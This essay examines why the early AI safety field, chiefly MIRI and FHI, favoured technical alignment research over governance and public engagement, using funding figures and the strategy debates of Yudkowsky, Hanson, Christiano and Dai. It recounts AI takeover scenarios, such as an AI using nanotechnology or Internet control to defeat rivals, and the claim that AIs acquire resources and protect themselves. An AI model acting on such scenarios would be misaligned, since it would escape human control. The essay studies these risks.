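# The early strategic choice in AI safety: technical research, or governance and public engagement

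## What the early field did, 2000 to 2022

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. The main concern is a future AI that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Between 2000 and 2022, few people took that prospect seriously, and those who did worked mostly in small non-profit organisations and university institutes, and later in AI companies.

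Their work falls into two broad kinds. Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. AI governance covers the laws, treaties, standards and institutions that shape how AI is built and used, as well as research on them. Governance work often goes together with public engagement, which includes efforts to inform, persuade or mobilise people outside the field, from books and press work to protest. All of this is distinct from work on capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Many early documents have a further category, strategy research, which studies how AI is likely to develop and which interventions would help. Strategy researchers often wrote about political questions, but they could work for years without meeting an official or a journalist.

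Critics of the early field say it put too much effort into alignment research and did not engage governments and the public until late. Its defenders say the choice was reasonable given what anyone could know and do at the time. The dispute depends partly on who did what and when, and several parts of the record do not fit the usual story that the field began as purely technical.

### MIRI: from building an AI to studying the mathematics

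Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, first aimed to build the kind of system it now warns against. The history on MIRI's website gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity* after the founding, Yudkowsky wrote that a private research team would design a "seed AI", a program able to improve itself, and that the institute did not plan to develop it as open-source software.

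That history is a later summary, and documents from the time don't fully fit it. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the mission on the institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's name for a superhuman AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the design features that would make an AI benevolent. Benevolence was therefore on the agenda almost from the start, but Yudkowsky seems to have changed his mind about how easily it would come. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) placed the change in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done in practice. According to MIRI's own chronology, most of its research had turned to alignment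 by 2003, more than a decade before anyone used that word for it.

The institute still aimed to build the AI after this turn. In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, interviewed some of the institute's staff. They told him they were laying the groundwork for a project to build a Friendly AI, and that the project might one day cost several million dollars a year. The whole institute then spent about $500,000 a year, and the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of the previous year's income.

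The notes from that interview are the closest thing to a record of how the early field spent its time. Karnofsky (2011) recorded that Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. Michael Vassar, the president, was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects such as nutrition. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman were trying to get the group's ideas into academic journals, partly for the prestige. Another researcher was preparing papers for a conference on general AI, and visiting fellows were working on models of friendliness and on why humanity has seen no sign of extraterrestrial life. Some of this work was technical theory, especially on how a program could keep rewriting its own code while keeping a constant goal, but most of the staff's hours evidently went to other things.

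The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) was similarly mixed. It put open problems in Friendly AI theory first among its core strategies but gave far more space to finding people and money. The Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology, drew about 1,000 people and coverage from outlets such as *TIME* and *The New York Times*. LessWrong, an online forum on rationality that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, had over 100,000 visitors a month. The institute planned to produce videos, pitch stories to National Public Radio and look for recruits at mathematics olympiads.

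The institute's plan included public outreach, but much of it was meant to attract donors and researchers. Yudkowsky's books, for instance, were to reach audiences that "may contain the technical researchers we need". The plan did not mention legislation, regulation, treaties or contact with officials. *So You Want to Save the World*, a LessWrong essay from the same period, made the same assumption about who was needed, telling readers that the world must be saved by "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers". This evidence supports the charge that the institute neglected politics much more strongly than the charge that it neglected publicity.

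In April 2013, after consulting more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It doubted that further outreach would add much value. It also noted that two university institutes, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, had begun doing the same outreach with prestige that MIRI could not match.

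MIRI preferred mathematics to strategy research mainly for practical reasons. It thought good strategy research was valuable but hard to buy, because few people had the knowledge for it and much of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. Strategy research also rested on assumptions that other academics might not share, whereas a mathematician could take up a precisely stated problem without caring whether it mattered to the world. MIRI mentioned with some pride that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one of its draft results within hours.

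One of these problems was the "Löbian obstacle". Suppose a program will replace itself only after proving that it can trust its successor's reasoning. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength cannot, in general, prove that whatever it proves is true. The program therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons as powerfully as it does, so an AI that repeatedly improves itself would need a way around this. MIRI worked on such problems by inviting a handful of mathematicians to workshops that cost about $5,000 each.

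The change was less abrupt than it looks from the announcement. MIRI explained in the outreach instalment of *2013 in Review*, a series of posts from early 2014, that it had provisionally decided on the cut in mid-2012, when Singularity University offered to buy the Summit. The wish to concentrate on research was older. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, a newsletter of spring 2013, Muehlhauser told supporters that the transition had been "our goal for roughly a decade". If so, the years of conferences and blogging were in part preparation for technical work that the institute had not yet been able to do. Its output supports this, since MIRI estimated in another instalment that it had published roughly as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined.

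MIRI narrowed its work gradually. Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategy research, and in *2013 in Review* (2014) MIRI still counted four strategic or expository papers among that year's public work. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said it would leave most public outreach to FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) at MIT, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. It would also leave most strategy research to other groups, mainly FHI, but also CSER and FLI "if they hire researchers". So MIRI thought of its specialisation as a division of labour, although some of the other groups did not yet have the staff to do their share.

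MIRI's later changes, up to 2022, were mostly in technical method. Nate Soares, who became executive director in 2015, said in an online Q&A that he expected to think "lots more about global coordination", but the biggest change he foresaw for the institute was closer contact with mainstream academics. In 2017, MIRI's leaders worried that superhuman AI might come sooner than they had thought, so they added a line of research that involved much more engineering. By 2020 they doubted that any of their existing research would produce useful results in time. They spent 2021 and 2022 looking for other plans and publishing their views on the risks, before the turn to policy and communications that MIRI described in 2024.

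### Oxford, and the move into machine learning

FHI, the field's other early centre, was never mainly technical. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened it at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future, and AI was one of several subjects. It specialised in what came to be called macrostrategy, broad reasoning about which risks matter most and in what order humanity should develop dangerous technologies. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risks from AI to a much wider readership and helped set off the publicity of 2015.

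*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, classifies 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 as "foundations and strategy". This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dataset has only nine events for the period and dates MIRI's founding to 2005, five years late. The category also combines FHI's philosophy with MIRI's mathematics, so the figure can't show how technical the early field was.

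From about 2016, a newer group of alignment researchers wanted to study the systems that companies were actually building. MIRI had looked for general mathematical results about idealised reasoners and had paid little attention to deep learning, the method behind most recent AI, in which large neural networks learn from data. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper on accidents in machine-learning systems, gave the newer group a list of questions that an ordinary machine-learning researcher could recognise. In the same year Russell started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with $5.6 million over two years from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was becoming the field's largest donor.

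The companies committed few staff to safety at first. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain about one each. MIRI, with seven research fellows, was still the largest technical group. That changed over the next five years. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and in 2021 two new organisations, Anthropic and Redwood Research, began working directly with large neural networks. Alignment research now had a place inside the industry, and its researchers needed to persuade AI researchers and executives more than legislators or voters.

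### The first governance bodies

AI governance became a recognisable specialism somewhat later. By 2017 Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist who had studied the causes of war, was building a research group on AI politics and policy at FHI. The group became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) the following year. In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe made the case for the subject and repeated a remark from a recent conference: "AI strategy today is where AI safety was two years ago." By his account, only a handful of people in the world had been thinking seriously and full-time about safety two years earlier.

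Dafoe's main argument linked governance to alignment. He conjectured that it might not be so hard to make an advanced AI do what its builder wants if the builder has enough time to test the finished system, much as a company tests a drug before selling it. Without that time, testing might be almost impossible. The outcome would then depend on whether developers had the time and the incentive to be careful, and a race between companies, or worse between countries, would take both away. If he was right, alignment research alone cannot make AI safe, because someone also has to prevent the race.

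Dafoe, the field's leading governance researcher, wanted people for policy engagement, outreach and media strategy as well as research. In 2017, however, he said the "site for governance today" was the Partnership on AI, a private-sector body that had recently admitted non-profit groups. He thought governments were likely to become more involved at some point, but he expected many officials to dismiss the risk. When someone asked whether humanity should simply not build such systems, he answered that the benefits were too large to ignore and that stopping AI progress was "politically infeasible". He was thus working towards better-managed development, and he ruled out the kind of halt that MIRI would later demand.

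In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to found Washington's first large institution of this kind, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The grant came to about $11 million a year, more than the entire AI safety field had spent in 2016. It is evidence that the field's donors did not ignore government before ChatGPT, but CSET covered security and emerging technology in general, and only part of its staff worked on the dangers of superhuman AI.

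### Counting the money and the people

The best early figures by type of work come from a 2017 article by Sebastian Farquhar for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes evidence-based giving. The same text is available as AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. Farquhar counted the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superhuman AI. The table gives his figures in millions of US dollars and the technical share calculated from them.

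| Year | Technical | Strategy | Ethics | Outreach | Total | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 54% |
| 2015 | 2.35 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.28 | 72% |
| 2016 | 4.66 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 6.56 | 71% |
| 2017 (forecast) | 5.66 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 1.10 | 9.09 | 62% |

In 2014, the field divided its money almost evenly between technical work, mostly at MIRI, and strategy research, mostly at FHI. As new money arrived over the next two years, technical spending grew nearly fivefold while strategy spending nearly doubled. Farquhar noticed the imbalance at the time and thought it probably arose because nobody had a clear way to train people for non-technical work. He warned of future gaps in communication with other AI researchers and in guidance for policy-makers. He also found little work devoted to outreach, largely because organisations were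 "stepping carefully" for fear of framing the issue badly.

Farquhar's figures support the broad pattern, but the exact shares may be wrong. He called his industry estimates very rough, having guessed researchers' time and priced each person at $300,000 a year. He left out people working on near-term AI policy, which makes the field look less political than a wider definition would. His zeros for outreach in 2014 and 2015 mean only that no organisation had a budget he classed that way. MIRI and FHI both did a good deal of outreach, and he allowed that *Superintelligence* itself might count. He also wrote that strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, but his own table implies about 60%.

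Donors who followed published advice had little reason to shift their giving toward governance or public engagement. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, a guide to charities in the field, compared them almost entirely by their research papers. It predicted that progress would come from persuading AI researchers through "technical outreach and publishing good work, not popular/political work".

In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* that around 300 people were working directly on the risk of existential catastrophe from AI. About two-thirds did technical research, and the rest were split between strategy, policy and advocacy. The charity also estimated that spending on the worst risks was around $50 million in 2020, compared with billions on advancing AI capabilities. By January 2023, in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*,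 it had raised its headcount to about 400, three-quarters of them technical, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gave a figure of about 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers. All three estimates imply that roughly a hundred people in the world were doing non-technical work on these risks when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and many of them were researchers who did no campaigning or lobbying.

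The agreement between the estimates is less reassuring than it seems, because they depend on similar judgements about whom to include. The 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, explains in a footnote that its estimate relies on guesses about what share of each organisation's employees in a database called AI Watch were working on existential risk. Such guesses matter most for the non-technical count. In the comments on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, one reader maintained that CSET had "well under 10 safety-focused researchers" and asked McAleese to recount CSER and FLI too. Because the non-technical total was only about a hundred, counting two or three such institutions differently would noticeably change the share of the field that worked on governance.

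## Why a small technical effort seemed the best strategy

MIRI's plans of 2011 and 2013 assumed that a few talented people with enough money could do more about the danger from AI than a political movement could. Yudkowsky had already set out the reasoning for this in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", which first circulated as a draft (Yudkowsky 2006) and then appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Only about four pages of the essay discuss strategy, but Yudkowsky stated his assumptions openly, so readers can check which ones his conclusion depends on.

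### Three kinds of strategy

Yudkowsky sorted plans for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy can fail catastrophically if one person or a small group doesn't cooperate. A majoritarian strategy works if most members of a large existing group cooperate, such as a legislature, a country's voters or the countries in the United Nations. A local strategy only needs enough will, talent and money in one place to do a specific task.

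He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. He thought majoritarian ones sometimes succeed, but only if people have decades to build a movement and defeat its opponents. He warned that history books describe the movements that had an impact and leave out the many more that came to nothing. The critical moments would also depend on luck and on whether the public was already willing to listen. He usually preferred local strategies because he thought raising $100 million, for example, would be "vastly easier" than pushing through a global political change.

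This comparison is weaker than it sounds because it compares the cost of trying one strategy with the difficulty of succeeding at another. A hundred million dollars would fund a research project that might fail, and the institute had nowhere near that much money. But Yudkowsky said only that local strategies are "ordinarily" the most plausible, and the rest of his argument depends on what AI itself would be like.

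He also applied the classification to technology in general, writing that speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy. The worldwide halt to AI that MIRI later demanded therefore belonged to the class he considered impossible. Since people can do little to speed up or slow down technologies, he advised them to ask instead which ones they would like to arrive first.

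### What would have to be true about AI

In Yudkowsky's analysis, the right strategy depends on how much damage a single AI system could do and whether Friendly AIs could protect people from hostile ones. He described four combinations of these factors.

| Assumptions about AI | Strategy that could work |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Majoritarian |
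| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage by itself, and one Friendly AI plus human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Local, and fairly easy |
| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can prevent or defeat hostile AIs if it is Friendly | Local, but extremely difficult |
| One AI can destroy humanity in spite of any Friendly AIs, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous, so in practice none |

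The majoritarian case resembles the world before nuclear and biological weapons, when most people cooperated and a defector could do only limited harm. Legislation would be useful in such a world because it could make researchers report how they intend to keep their AIs Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs cause damage. It would not prevent every mistake, but it might ensure that most AIs were Friendly, which would be enough. In the easy local case, institutions would also need to tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones, so that they could give power to the Friendly ones and take it back if necessary.

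Yudkowsky compared the hopeless case to dealing cards from a deck. If people keep building AIs and nothing can stop them, someone eventually deals the ace of clubs. He used the same comparison against plans to build only AIs that never grow beyond a fixed level of ability. Unless those limited AIs can defeat unlimited ones or stop people from building them, they don't change the outcome.

He expected the difficult local case, which he called a first-mover effect, where the outcome for intelligent life from Earth depends mainly on the makeup of whichever mind first passes a key threshold of intelligence. He suggested several possible thresholds. For example, one AI might work out how proteins fold three days before its nearest rival, develop advanced nanotechnology six hours before the rival does, and use those six hours to disable the rival's research. Another might take over the computers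 on the Internet and keep everyone else from using them.

Another threshold was the point at which self-improvement sustains itself, which Yudkowsky compared to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each self-improvement an AI makes leads on average to 0.9994 more. The process then dies out after about 1,700 improvements in total (1 divided by 0.0006). If the average is 1.0006 instead, each round is slightly larger than the last and the process continues. A tiny difference in the AI's ability could therefore determine whether its self-improvement dies out or keeps growing.

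He had three further reasons to expect a sharp jump. The gap between a stupid person and Einstein looks large to people but is small on the scale of possible minds. Human ancestors became far more effective in the world quite suddenly, even though natural selection had acted on them at a roughly steady rate. An AI that reached some level of competence might acquire much more hardware at once. To show how quickly intelligence could become physical power, he imagined an AI that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory, finds someone to mix the resulting proteins, and builds up from there to nanotechnology in about a week. He offered this as one imaginable route, not as a prediction.

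If there is a first-mover effect, a law that most people obey does not help, because a single defector could still build the first powerful AI. A small group could in principle protect everyone by building the first powerful AI itself and making it Friendly, but it would have to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone else finished a less careful design.

### Preparing for a jump that might not come

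Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps were most likely, but he did not want everything to depend on them. In a sentence that appears in his draft but not in the published chapter, he declined to give narrow confidence intervals and concluded that a strategy must not leave people worse off if no jump comes. He believed technical preparation met this requirement because an AI designed to remain Friendly under extreme conditions should remain Friendly under milder ones, just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. If no jump came, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly. He thought a plan designed for slow growth, however, would fail catastrophically if growth turned out to be fast.

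This argument justifies doing technical research rather than nothing, but it is much less convincing as a reason to choose research over politics, because it ignores what else the same people and money could have done. Yudkowsky himself says that a political movement takes decades. If the field waits to see whether a jump is coming before starting a movement, the movement may be too late in the case where it could have worked.

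The bridge comparison also assumes that the people who build AI will use the safe design. Yudkowsky himself saw the danger that they would not. Elsewhere in the 2008 chapter, he called neural networks opaque and said that the most powerful techniques of the time were basically incompatible with what Friendly AI required. His nightmare was a world with many mature AI techniques, none of which could be used to build a Friendly AI without redoing decades of work. In such a world, a design for extreme conditions would not help even in mild conditions unless someone first persuaded the industry to change its methods.

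By 2013 the plan had become more openly competitive. In a post on MIRI's blog called *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, Yudkowsky listed the beliefs behind the research programme:

- A self-improving AI could become vastly more intelligent than people.
- High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal.
- Most goals give an AI reasons to acquire resources and protect itself.
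- Human values are too complex to sum up in a simple rule.
- Leaving out even a part of those values could ruin the future.

He inferred that a Friendly AI is possible but takes much more work than an equally powerful AI whose builders do not care about its goals. Much of this extra work was basic research, which is slow, so it had to start early. He also concluded that a careful project would need some advantage over careless ones, which have less to do and will finish first by default. The 2013 post therefore adds a reason for urgency to the 2008 argument. It also implies that the local strategy is harder, because the small group must finish before its rivals despite having more work to do.

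### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how much each assumption matters. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose people who worry about AI must put all their effort into either technical preparation or a political movement, and let p be the chance of a sharp jump. Technical preparation prevents disaster with chance a if there is a jump and chance b if there is not. The movement cannot prevent disaster if there is a jump, but does so with chance c if there is not.

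The overall chance of success is then pa + (1 − p)b for technical work and (1 − p)c for politics. If c is larger than b, technical work is the better choice whenever

p > (c − b) / (a + c − b).

The last column of the table gives this threshold for several cases. In one of them, the movement also has some chance of success, d, if there is a jump, so a − d replaces a in the formula.

| Illustrative case | a | b | c | d | Technical work is better if p exceeds |
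|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The technical problem is very hard | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.80 |
| The technical problem is easier | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Technical work is more useful without a jump | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Politics can help even with a jump | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

In the first case, someone who puts the chance of a jump at 70% should still choose politics. Believing that a jump is likely is therefore not enough to justify the technical strategy. One must also believe that a small group has a reasonable chance of solving the problem, which Yudkowsky himself called extremely difficult. The model also helps explain MIRI's later history. When its leaders lost confidence in their research around 2020, their estimate of *a* fell. This raised the probability of a jump needed to justify technical work, even if they were as sure of a jump as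 before.

Yudkowsky claimed that preparation for a jump would also be useful without one. If technical work would be at least as valuable as governance and public engagement without a jump, then it is the better choice however likely a jump is. But its value without a jump could easily be small. Without a first-mover effect, most developers would have to use the safe methods for the work to help, and getting them to do so may take the kind of persuasion or legislation that the technical strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

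The assumption that politics is useless in a jump is probably the most important one, and Yudkowsky said little to defend it. The assumption is natural if governments act only once the danger is visible, because a jump would leave them no time. But a political movement could have won its laws years earlier. If politics were as likely as technical work to succeed in a jump, it would be the better choice in the first case at any value of p.

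Yudkowsky would have replied that laws cannot help when a single defector can destroy the world. He wrote that whether a defector can do this is a natural feature of AI, no more subject to human decision than the speed of light. That may be true of what a finished AI could do, but politics partly determines whether a defector can get the means to build one. If building one takes scarce equipment, the countries that control the equipment can refuse to supply it, and a majority could then restrain the rest. This would not work if building one takes only ideas and ordinary computers.

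The model also allows only an all-or-nothing choice, which real organisations do not face. Suppose half the effort achieves 70% of what the full effort would, and the two kinds of work succeed or fail independently. In the second case in the table, with an even chance of a jump, putting everything into either kind of work succeeds 15% of the time, while splitting the effort equally succeeds about 20% of the time. If early work is more productive than later work, even a good argument for starting with technical research does little to show that it should have received most of the money.

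### If AI improves gradually

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the first-mover effect in a long exchange with Yudkowsky, mostly in 2008. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In *What I Think, If Not Why*, one of his posts from the exchange, Yudkowsky defined a fast rise as one that took weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

Hanson looked at how much economic growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the industrial revolution, and suggested that another speedup of that kind could leave the world economy doubling every week to every month, compared with roughly every fifteen years now. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one project could leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected progress in AI to come from many modest innovations and a great deal of accumulated knowledge, which developers would buy,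 copy and learn from one another. Farming and industry had transformed the world without one small team taking it over. If AI spreads in the same way, no single system will determine the outcome, and it makes more sense to work on the laws and institutions under which many AIs will operate.

So the strategic argument depends less on speed than on the size of the leader's lead. A 2008 review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* on the blog Bayesian Investor made this point. The reviewer found some of Yudkowsky's claims about the speed of an AI takeover implausible, but noted that the argument needed only an important first-mover advantage. A leader wins if its lead lasts longer than the time it needs to overpower its rivals. A project years ahead might manage this at a moderate pace, while one only days ahead would need something like the explosive growth Yudkowsky imagined.

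Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. His test was whether world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expected that it would. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at some valuable task, someone will probably build one that is fairly good at it, and that system will already be changing the economy. He was also not persuaded by Yudkowsky's evidence from human ancestors, because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build technology. A sudden improvement there is therefore weak evidence about a field in which many well-funded people are deliberately pursuing the same improvement.

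On Christiano's view, governments and voters would see powerful AI before it became uncontrollable, which should make politics more likely to succeed. But researchers could also test their methods on weaker systems and correct mistakes, so technical work would be more likely to succeed too. In the model, a gradual takeoff makes a jump less likely and probably raises both b and c, and whether it favours politics depends on which rises more. Christiano himself continued to work mainly on alignment research. Belief in a gradual takeoff therefore gave people a reason to move from MIRI's mathematics to experiments on real systems, but a less clear reason to leave technical work altogether.

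Events since 2006 have not settled the question. In the sixteen years between Yudkowsky's draft and ChatGPT, AI systems improved without any one of them taking control of the world. A movement that began in 2006 would have had most of the time he said such movements need. But nobody could have been sure of that in 2006, and years of steady progress do not rule out a threshold that no system has yet reached.

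Later writers on governance have also argued that the best strategy depends on such assumptions. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares international cooperation, a bid for strategic advantage and a global moratorium. It finds cooperation most effective when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy, and a bid for advantage more attractive when time is short or alignment is moderately difficult, especially if other countries seem unlikely to cooperate. In RAND's formal model of the race towards artificial general intelligence, each competitor faces a similar trade-off between the benefits of moving first and the risks of moving faster. This points to a problem with the first-mover argument, because the belief that the first AI will decide everything may persuade careful people to build it safely but gives careless people just as strong a reason to hurry.

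### Was the plan bad even if alignment was easy?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime contributor to LessWrong, thinks that relying on a small technical group was a bad plan even if the technical problem was easy. He set out this view at length in a 2025 post, but he had been making related criticisms for two decades, so his objection is not only hindsight. In 2004 he suggested that the Singularity Institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI and by looking into ways of increasing human intelligence.

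Dai was criticising MIRI's plan from around 2013, which he described as building a "world-altering Friendly AI". MIRI's documents differ on how firmly it was committed to building one itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, from October 2013, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, "so our mission: just go do it". Earlier that year, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI "or at least, a functional equivalent" as the builder. The two had agreed on new bylaws under which MIRI would build such an AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary. Dai first wrote that the AI was meant to "take over the world", but softened his wording after other commenters objected.

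Dai made five complaints about the plan. The team would have to build its own controversial answers to deep philosophical questions into an AI, including what makes anything good. It might miss dangers that are hard to recognise, which he calls "illegible safety problems". The people in charge would be in a position to seize enormous power. They would expose the whole world to a risk most people had never accepted. Finally, he thought the plan had sped up the race to build AI and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money.

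The complaint about hidden dangers bears most directly on the choice of a small group. Dai compared the plan with cryptography, where experts publish proofs that a method is secure and the whole research community has an incentive to find mistakes. Even there, people have broken some widely used methods years later because a proof rested on a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret would face a much harder problem with far less outside checking. Dai had once asked Yudkowsky how his teammates would catch his mistakes if he were the team's only philosopher.

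Carl Shulman had already offered a defence on this point. *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, an earlier LessWrong post, quotes him as saying that one of the main reasons to have a small team was that it could "actually stop and abandon a line of research" that it couldn't show to be safe. The post argues in reply that philosophers have almost never solved an important problem so completely that they agree on the solution. If so, a truly cautious team might never finish. The local strategy needs a team cautious enough to stop when it should and confident enough to go ahead before its rivals, and it is hard to see how a small secret group could know it had the balance right.

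Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied to Dai in the comments. He described his reply as about three-quarters his honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy, and said he had not been around at the time. He accepted that the first four complaints describe terrible things, but thought there was basically no hope of avoiding them. He argued that someone will eventually build superhuman AI, and that whoever does will probably use doubtful philosophy, overlook hidden problems, gain dangerous power and impose the risk on everyone else. A large international project might be fairer, but he did not expect it to turn out better than MIRI would have in 2010. He argued that if the project waited for the world to agree, somebody else would build the AI in the meantime.

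Byrnes's reply depends on his belief that superhuman AI needs ideas more than large amounts of computing power. If he is right, hardly anyone can stop a determined small group, and Yudkowsky's old argument against majoritarian strategies is still strong. If powerful AI needs rare and expensive hardware, delay looks more practical, and people could have chosen to avoid the faults that Dai listed.

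Byrnes also rejected making people more intelligent first. He argued that more geniuses would speed up work on AI capabilities as well as safety, so the same outcome would arrive sooner. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky had opposed waiting for such people mainly because he thought human enhancement would probably take too long. In response to Dai's charge that the plan had sped up the race, Byrnes distinguished trying to build a Friendly AI from publicising the danger, and doubted that the attempt to build one had much effect.

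Another commenter defended the plan as conditional. A group could try to solve the problem, use the solution if it held up under thorough checking, and otherwise build nothing. The commenter thought that nobody should build superhuman AI, but that if somebody was going to do so anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. Dai answered that he would have judged MIRI less harshly if it had said that nobody should build superhuman AI while it was pursuing its plan, but he could find no such statement. The closest remark in the 2008 chapter is that the only defence against hostile AI is not to build it, which is "also excellent advice". Yudkowsky was referring only to hostile AI, and he went on to recommend building Friendly AI.

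The same commenter had in mind a more limited AI than the one Dai was criticizing. By 2017 MIRI was describing a system that would carry out a specific task to give humanity time, rather than one that would shape the whole future according to human values. A standard example is an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. The builders of such a system would have fewer philosophical questions to answer, but Dai doubted that it would give lasting protection, since everyone could start making new chips the next day.

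Dai's plan of comparison, with its open review and many participants, has another advantage over a secret project. *Welcome New Players*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies future technologies, raises the problem of how others would react to an AI that was about to take control of everything. Those who expect to lose power have a reason to attack first, which makes such a project dangerous even before the AI is finished. The local strategy assumes that one group can do the whole job alone, but governments and rivals that learn of the project may interfere.

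A related argument took place in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a thread of Dai's brief posts. Dai listed the race to build a Friendly AI among the harmful habits the field had inherited from Yudkowsky. One alignment researcher defended the race, explaining that racing meant working as fast as possible, not trying to beat other people. The researcher saw no conflict between this and a ban on unsafe AI, and argued that good governance could only buy time, so the final solution had to be technical. Diminishing returns were still a reason to invest in both governance and technical work, in the researcher's view. Someone else replied that the problem was making the race "Plan A", because the main plan gets the most resources. They added that MIRI's version of the race was hardly cooperative, since MIRI had kept its research closed and trusted nobody else to build the AI.

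A third participant in Dai's thread questioned whether the field had ever given up a real alternative. This person had believed since the early 1990s that no pause would last long enough to be useful, and had later become less hopeful that even a very long pause would let anyone solve the problem. On that view, every strategy was a poor bet, including the technical one. Dai sees the same difficulty as a reason to try to slow AI down. If people are as bad at philosophy and strategy as he believes, they need time to get better at both first.

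## Distrust of governments and doubts about coordination

Doubts that any pause would last long enough to help, like those in Dai's thread, went back many years. They rested on several beliefs that people often treated as one. Some thought governments would never understand the problem. Others feared that governments would understand it well enough to start a race, or that any rules would bind only the most careful developers. On LessWrong, some also worried that political argument would damage the community's thinking. Each belief needs separate evidence, and some of them conflict.

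### Ignorant governments or racing governments

In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Muehlhauser asked whether decision-makers could cope with human-level AI without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. He was concerned partly because he thought elites had handled the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War badly, and partly because AI might arrive too suddenly for anyone to prepare. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" and called Yudkowsky "famously pessimistic" on the subject. He thought the question deserved more investigation, and warned that the opinions he and two interns had collected were not strong evidence.

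MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) was a more systematic attempt. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. MIRI asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled past events that resembled the invention of AGI in some way, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. Several of the cases were of little use. Geomagnetic storms were far too small a risk to compare with AGI, the eradication of smallpox was only somewhat similar, and Sinick had looked at cyberwarfare, ozone-depleting chemicals and the Cuban missile crisis too briefly to offer even initial thoughts. MIRI published these findings in September 2013, five months after announcing its move towards mathematics, so they were probably not the basis for that decision.

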